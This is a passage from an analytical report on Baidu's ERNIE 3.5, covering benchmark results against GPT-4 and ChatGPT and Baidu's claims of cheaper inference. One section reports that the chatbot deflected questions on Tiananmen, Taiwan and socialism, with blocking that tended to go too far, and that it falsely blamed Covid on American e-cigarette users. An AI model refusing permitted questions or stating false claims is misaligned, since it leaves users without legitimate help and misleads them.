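Tests on classical texts gave a similar result. *AC-EVAL* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used 3,245 multiple-choice questions on ancient Chinese, covering history, customs, word meanings and the interpretation of poems and prose. The models tested, in February 2024, included ERNIE-Bot 4.0 and a separate "ERNIE-Bot" with no version number, which was probably ERNIE 3.5. The unnumbered model got 59.36% right, against 56.20% for GPT-4 and 44.72% for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). When the prompt included solved examples, its lead over GPT-4 shrank from 3.2 points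 to 1.5, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of this size. Its lead over ChatGPT stayed above 14 points with or without the examples.

Qwen-14B-Chat, a small model that Alibaba releases for free, also outscored GPT-4. It got 61.14% without examples, which put it above ERNIE-Bot as well. Wei and colleagues concluded that models trained mainly on English are weak at ancient Chinese.

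GPT-4 was much stronger than ERNIE Bot in mathematics on a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, which scored written answers automatically. They tested ERNIE Bot through its web page and did not record the version. It came eighth of 19 models, averaging 32.04 over six subject areas, while GPT-4 came first with 37.89. About five of the 5.85 points between them came from mathematics, where ERNIE Bot scored 16.92 and GPT-4 scored 47. In each of the other five areas, the two models were within about two points of each other, and ERNIE Bot was slightly ahead on the judicial exam.

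The answer format could explain some of that gap, but the weakness was probably real. For most of the mathematics questions, the model had to put its final answer on a last line beginning with a fixed phrase so that a program could extract it. A correct answer in the wrong place might have lost most of its marks. But ERNIE 3.5 also trailed GPT-4 badly on AlignBench, which had no such rule. Zeng and colleagues didn't include GPT-3.5, so their results can't be used to check the claim that ERNIE 3.5 beat ChatGPT.

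### The rankings of summer 2023

Chinese institutions published their own rankings that summer, and press reports of the best-known one seem to contradict each other. The Xinhua Institute's *人工智能大模型体验报告* (2023), published in June, tested the leading chatbots with 300 questions and scored them on basic abilities, "IQ", "EQ" (emotional intelligence) and usefulness at work. The South China Morning Post reported that ERNIE Bot trailed both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. But Chen, in *Chinese tech giant Baidu's Ernie Bot tops the ranking of Chinese AI*, reported that it beat ChatGPT and ranked second to GPT-4.

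Both reports can be right, because Chen was describing only the IQ part, which covers common sense, logic and subject knowledge. The institute scored each of the four parts separately and combined the scores into an overall index, so ERNIE Bot could beat ChatGPT on IQ and still finish behind it overall. This also fits the later tests, where ERNIE did better against ChatGPT on knowledge than on general conversation.

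It is less clear which model the institute tested. Chen's article is dated 12 June, 15 days before Baidu announced ERNIE 3.5, but Baidu dates the model's launch to May. The chatbot might have been running on the old model or the new one, so the result is weak evidence about ERNIE 3.5. A test by the Chinese site CLUE, which the South China Morning Post covered in the same article, is weak evidence for the same reason. The two best Chinese models in that test, from Qihoo 360 and iFlytek, ranked below GPT-3.5, so ERNIE Bot did too if it took part.

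ERNIE Bot was almost certainly running on ERNIE 3.5 by August, when it lost first place in the Xinhua Institute's tests. The institute's *人工智能大模型体验报告2.0* (2023) used 500 questions, new weights for the four parts and a comparison group of university-educated people. iFlytek's SparkDesk came first among the Chinese models, according to Ma's *iFlytek's SparkDesk ranks first in domestic AI large language models* (2023). The institute still counted ERNIE Bot among the leaders in basic abilities. TechNode's *Chinese state-run news agency acknowledges AI's positive influences* (2023) reported that the institute judged ERNIE Bot's command of language the "most impressive" but considered SparkDesk and ChatGLM better at logic.

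ERNIE Bot didn't necessarily get worse, since the questions and weights had changed and its rivals had released new versions. The institute also admitted in June that its results were partly subjective. Because its leader changed within two months, the ranking is weak evidence of which model was best, but it does show that ERNIE 3.5 had no secure lead even among Chinese models.

Tsinghua University's journalism school also evaluated seven models, including ERNIE Bot and GPT-4, on output quality, ease of use and performance, and "safety and compliance". The Hong Kong researchers criticised such evaluations for covering too few models and relying on small panels of experts who gave each answer a single overall mark.

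### Questions the chatbot avoided

Once the chatbot was open to everyone, journalists tried questions that the benchmarks had left out. On the first day, AFP's reporters found that it handled everyday questions easily. When they asked about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, it suggested changing the subject. When they asked about Taiwan, it stated the Chinese government's position and then suggested talking about something else.

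The Economist tried the chatbot a few days later and ran into similar evasions, including on the drawbacks of socialism. The chatbot also falsely said that Covid-19 began among American users of e-cigarettes and reached Wuhan on imported lobsters. Rumours like these had circulated on the Chinese internet, so it may have picked up the claim from its training data or from retrieved pages. Its good record on obscure facts didn't extend to every subject, though a few trials by reporters aren't enough to establish how often it made such errors.

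The evasions are explained by the Interim Measures, which hold Baidu responsible for what its chatbot writes. Having to deal with regulators over a forbidden answer is worse for Baidu than annoying a user by refusing a harmless question, so a company in its position will tend to block too much. The refusals are therefore poor evidence of what the model knew, but they did limit what people could use it for.

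Hardly any of this shows up in test scores, for several reasons:

- Exam questions on politics have an official answer. A model that picks the approved option in C-Eval's paper on Mao Zedong Thought gets the mark and has no reason to refuse.
- Testers removed sensitive material. Liu and colleagues kept only questions they considered "safe and insensitive".
- Cheng and colleagues did count a refusal as a failure, unless the question really had no answer. But they asked about subjects such as folklore, science and ancient history, which gave the chatbot little to refuse.
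- Some rankings reward refusals. The Hong Kong researchers gave high marks for declining risky requests, such as those that would invade someone's privacy, and ERNIE 4.0 came first in that part. Tsinghua's category of "safety and compliance" may have worked in a similar way.

Even when a benchmark marks a refusal as wrong, a small number of refusals barely changes the average score. A model that refused 100 of the 12,342 questions in C-Eval's test set would lose at most 0.8 points.

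## The speed and cost claims

Baidu also said that ERNIE 3.5 was far cheaper to run than the model behind the chatbot of March 2023. Outsiders could test ERNIE's answers, but only Baidu could inspect the machines and software that determine the cost of producing them. The evidence is therefore a series of figures from Baidu, which grew over about a year. The comparison is with the March 2023 version, though the reports from July and November 2023 omit this.

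| Date | Occasion | Inference (running the model) | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Company announcement | Cost down to a tenth | |
| May 2023 | Earnings call | Queries per second up almost 10 times | |
| June 2023 | Launch of ERNIE 3.5 | Throughput up 17 times | Throughput doubled |
| July 2023 | World AI Conference | Speed up 30 times | Speed up "two times" |
| August 2023 | Earnings call | Queries per second up more than 30 times | Throughput tripled |
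| November 2023 | Description of the technology | Efficiency up over 50 times | |
| February 2024 | Earnings call | Cost about 1% | |
| May 2024 | Earnings call | Cost about 1% | Efficiency 5.1 times |

### Checking the figures

Reports of the April figure conflict. Dong and JW Insights' *Chinese tech giant Baidu reduces reasoning cost for its ChatGBT-like ERNIE Bot* reported that Baidu had cut the cost of inference to a tenth. Jiemian News' *Baidu's Ernie Bot undergoes major upgrades to improve performance* gave the same figure for the cost of training, which is almost certainly a mistake. In May, Robin Li told analysts that "normalized queries per second", a measure of inference, had risen almost tenfold since March, according to the transcript in AllMind's *BIDU Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2023). And if training had become ten times cheaper by April, Baidu would be unlikely to have advertised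 only a doubling of training speed in June.

The "doubled" of June and the "tripled" of August are probably the same figure. uSMART's *百度(09888.HK):飛槳平台凝聚750萬名開發者 文心大模型3.5推理速度提升30倍*, which covers the July conference, gives the gain in training speed as 提升兩倍, literally "raise two times". Strictly, this means an increase of twice the original speed, which triples it, but it can also be read loosely as doubling. The English phrase "2 times faster" is ambiguous in the same way. TMTPost's *Baidu Large AI Model Ernie 3.5 Training 2 Times Faster Than 3.0* (Li, 2023) uses it in the headline and "doubled" in the text.

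The July statement matches the August figures in AllMind's *BIDU Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) on inference, so both are probably based on the same measurements, and the July phrase more likely means "tripled". If Baidu used the same phrase in June, a translator could easily have written "doubled". Alternatively, training may really have become faster over the summer, as inference apparently did.

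Baidu announced its tenfold gain on 25 April, less than six weeks after the chatbot's launch and before the date it gives for ERNIE 3.5's release, so the gain must have come from the older model, ERNIE 3.0. In June, Baidu said ERNIE 3.5 had 17 times the throughput of ERNIE 3.0. This compared the new model with the old one as it ran in March. If Baidu measured both gains in the same way, ERNIE 3.5 had only about 1.7 times the throughput that ERNIE 3.0 had reached by April.

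The figure then rose from 17 to 30 within weeks, with no new model. Either Baidu's engineers were still speeding up the software or Baidu had changed how it measured, so the multiple isn't a fixed property of ERNIE 3.5.

Robin Li applied the 1% figure to ERNIE 3.5 by name in February 2024, when he said its inference cost was "only about 1% of the March 2023 version", according to Insider Monkey's *Baidu, Inc. (NASDAQ:BIDU) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). TechNode's *Baidu's profit halved in Q4, CEO discloses AI-generated revenue of $91.2 million* (2024) reported the same figure as a fall of 99%. On the next call, transcribed in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), he applied the 1% to "ERNIE", a family that by then included ERNIE 4.0 and several lightweight models. The training figure of 5.1 times comes only from that later call, so it may have little to do with ERNIE 3.5,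 which Baidu had first trained a year earlier.

### What the multiples mean

The cost of an answer is the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the number of answers it produces per hour. To use invented numbers, if a server costs 100 yuan an hour and the March version answers 100 questions an hour on it, each answer costs 1 yuan. At the same hourly cost, an answer would cost about 5.9% as much with 17 times the throughput, 3.3% with 30 times, and 1% with 100 times.

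Most of the saving came from the first tenfold gain, which takes 90% off the original cost. Going from a 30-fold gain to a 100-fold gain takes off only another 2.3 percentage points of the original cost, but it still matters to a company with a growing service because the same budget pays for more than three times as many answers.

A fall in cost to 1% of its earlier level doesn't prove that throughput rose a hundredfold, since cheaper chips or busier machines would also reduce the cost per answer. Both are plausible here. Robin Li said in May 2024 that Baidu could now combine chips from different makers, including less advanced ones, in one cluster. Requests to ERNIE from other companies' software also rose from around 50 million a day in December to about 200 million a day by April, and a server costs nearly as much when idle as when busy.

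Throughput also differs from response time, although Li's report describes ERNIE 3.5 as running "17 times faster". Batching, a standard technique in which a chip works on many users' requests together, illustrates the difference. Fetching the model's parameters from memory takes much of the time needed to produce each piece of text, and one fetch can serve the whole batch. Suppose a chip needs 10 seconds to answer one request alone and 16 seconds to answer 32 requests together. Batching then raises throughput 20-fold, from 6 answers a minute to 120, but each user waits 6 seconds longer.

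*AI Inference*, a page by the chip maker NVIDIA, treats total throughput, cost per million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and speed per user as separate measures. Baidu's figures cover throughput and cost, so they don't show that a person using ERNIE Bot in August 2023 got an answer sooner than an invited tester had in March.

Robin Li told analysts in May 2024 that bringing ERNIE into Baidu's search engine had taken longer than expected, because search has hundreds of millions of users and is very sensitive to cost and response time. About 11% of search result pages contained generated text at that point. Baidu's large models still seemed too slow or too expensive to answer every search, even after a 99% fall in cost.

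### Where the gains could have come from

Baidu mainly credited PaddlePaddle, its deep-learning framework, which is the software that turns the description of a model into instructions for the chips. Robin Li said in May 2023 that Baidu had made PaddlePaddle, the language model and its cloud computers work better together. Haifeng Wang gave a similar account in July. China Daily's *The Key Technologies of Knowledge-enhanced Large Language Model* (2023), the source of the November figure, also gives a similar account.

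None of these accounts describes the changes in detail, but the usual methods for such tuning are well known. Engineers merge several small operations into one, so that the chip doesn't write intermediate results to memory and read them back. They also remove needless copying and keep one processor busy while another prepares its next task. PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* (2026) credits these same steps for a record speed with a model from Alibaba. A company that controls both the framework and the model can make such changes without waiting for anyone else, so Baidu's explanation is credible but incomplete.

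Tuning of this kind is unlikely to yield a factor of 100 by itself, however. Three other techniques could have contributed:

- Batching can raise throughput many times over, as in the example above. A prototype built for a small invited test might well have used little of it.
- Lower-precision arithmetic stores each parameter in fewer bits, so the chip has less to fetch. A model with 300 billion parameters takes up 600 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 150 at 4 bits. The rounding can make answers worse.
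- A smaller model needs less computation for every word. ERNIE 3.5, whose size is unknown, could have been much smaller than the March model.

These gains multiply, so a hundredfold gain doesn't require any single breakthrough. As a made-up example, a factor of 8 from batching, 2 from lower precision, 3 from a smaller model and 2 from better software would give a total of 96.

Baidu mentioned neither batching nor precision in its statements of the 2023 figures, but it did describe low-precision inference for a later model. *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT*, the download page for a 2025 model, mentions a method for storing parameters in 4 or even 2 bits. Baidu calls the method lossless, which presumably means that the answers don't get worse, since the rounded numbers can't be identical to the originals. We can't assume that ERNIE 3.5 already used this method.

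Baidu confirmed in 2024 that it was using smaller models. It offered customers lightweight versions of ERNIE and a system that splits a query into tasks and sends each to a suitable model, reserving ERNIE 3.5 and 4.0 for the hardest. This lowers the average cost of an answer without making ERNIE 3.5 cheaper, which is a good reason to prefer February's 1% figure to May's when judging the cost of ERNIE 3.5 itself.

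### Did cheaper inference make the public launch possible?

Baidu argued that efficiency mattered for users as well as for its own finances. In June 2023, Robin Li said the efficiency gains made the model faster and cheaper to upgrade, according to the South China Morning Post. In February 2024, he said lower costs would make ERNIE "increasingly accessible to users and enterprises".

The argument about access is strong. Pandaily's figure of 33.42 million questions on the chatbot's opening day averages about 390 a second. If Baidu's August figure is right, the March version would have needed 30 times as many machines to answer them. But cost didn't determine the launch date. Baidu had already applied for approval by the May call, when the gain was only about tenfold, and Robin Li promised a large-scale release as soon as the government agreed.

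Cheaper inference could also help Baidu update the model, because training on human feedback requires generating many answers. But Baidu had already upgraded the chatbot four times by late April, before it reported most of the gains. Some of those upgrades may have been the speed improvements.

A lower cost per answer didn't mean lower spending. Baidu reported in August 2023 that its research costs had risen, partly because of servers and cloud services for ERNIE Bot. The 1% figure can't be checked against Baidu's accounts, because chief financial officer Rong Luo said in May 2024 that the computing costs of inference go into "cost of revenue", which also includes large payments for content and web traffic.

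### A slow start and missing conditions

The biggest weakness in Baidu's figures is that they measure gains over a March version that was probably very inefficient, since engineers rarely find a tenfold gain within six weeks in well-tuned software. That inefficiency would be understandable in a product Baidu had hurried out for invited testers, but it makes the later multiples look more impressive than they are. The figures also don't show whether ERNIE 3.5 was cheaper to run than ChatGPT, because Baidu compared it only with its own earlier model.

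The training figure suggests the same thing. Engineers often measure training efficiency as the share of a chip's maximum computing speed that goes into useful work on the model. If Baidu meant this measure and the chips were the same, the share must have been below 20% in March 2023 to grow 5.1 times, because it can't exceed 100%. For ERNIE 4.5, Baidu reported the share itself, up to 47%, according to TechNode. That is more useful than a multiple because other companies can compare it with their own.

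Baidu also left out the conditions of its measurements. Throughput depends on the chips, the length of the questions and answers, the numerical precision and how long users are prepared to wait. A public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis lists the model, text lengths and precision, and compares systems at a fixed response speed. Baidu's "normalized" queries per second may have accounted for some of these factors, but Robin Li didn't explain the term. If the figure wasn't adjusted for length, Baidu could have raised it by making the answers shorter.

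Outsiders can check such claims more easily for some later models than for others. Anyone with enough hardware can download ERNIE 4.5 and time it. Baidu claimed a 94% cut in pre-training costs for ERNIE 5.1 but didn't release the model for download. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* noted that outsiders couldn't verify the model's reported performance.

The claim that ERNIE 3.5 was "50 per cent better" is vaguer still. In June 2023, Baidu said that "model performance" had improved by more than 50% since March. The Chinese term in uSMART's report, 模型效果, refers to the quality of the results, and the report lists it separately from training and inference speed. But the reports don't name a test or a scale, and the meaning of 50% depends heavily on both. China Science Daily gave ERNIE 3.5 a score of 71.93 on C-Eval. If that score was 50% higher than the March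 model's, the March model would have scored about 48. If ERNIE 3.5 made half as many errors, which someone might also call a 50% improvement, the March score would have been about 44. Baidu could also have meant ratings by its own staff. The figure can't be tested, and it adds nothing to the comparison with ChatGPT.

### Prices as indirect evidence

If ERNIE became much cheaper to run, prices should eventually have reflected it. From late 2023, Baidu offered ERNIE 3.5 free in the chatbot and charged 59.9 yuan a month for ERNIE 4.0. Free access is only weak evidence that ERNIE 3.5 was cheap to run, because companies often give products away at a loss to attract users.

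*Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* (Lim, 2025) reported Baidu's February 2025 announcement that the whole chatbot would be free from 1 April. Baidu cited "inference cost reductions", but Lim also described price competition as an alternative explanation. Chinese companies had cut the prices of AI services steeply in 2024 to win customers, and DeepSeek and ByteDance had released very cheap services in January 2025.

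The timing suggests that competition prompted the change. Baidu had announced the 99% fall in ERNIE 3.5's cost a year earlier but kept charging for ERNIE 4.0, then dropped the charge within weeks of its rivals' releases. Baidu could reply that ERNIE 4.0 took longer to become cheap. In that case, the move to free access is evidence about the newer models, since ERNIE 3.5 was already free.

Competition and falling costs can both be part of the explanation, since a company can't keep answering millions of questions for free unless each answer is cheap. But rivals' costs were probably falling too. Alibaba cut the prices of its main cloud products by 15% to 50% in the same week of April 2023 that Baidu announced its tenfold gain. Dong attributed the cheaper AI products from Alibaba and Tencent to efficiency gains across the field.

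Prices also depend heavily on the model. In November 2025, Baidu charged developers $0.85 per million input tokens for ERNIE 5.0, nearly eight times the $0.11 it charged for ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, according to VentureBeat.
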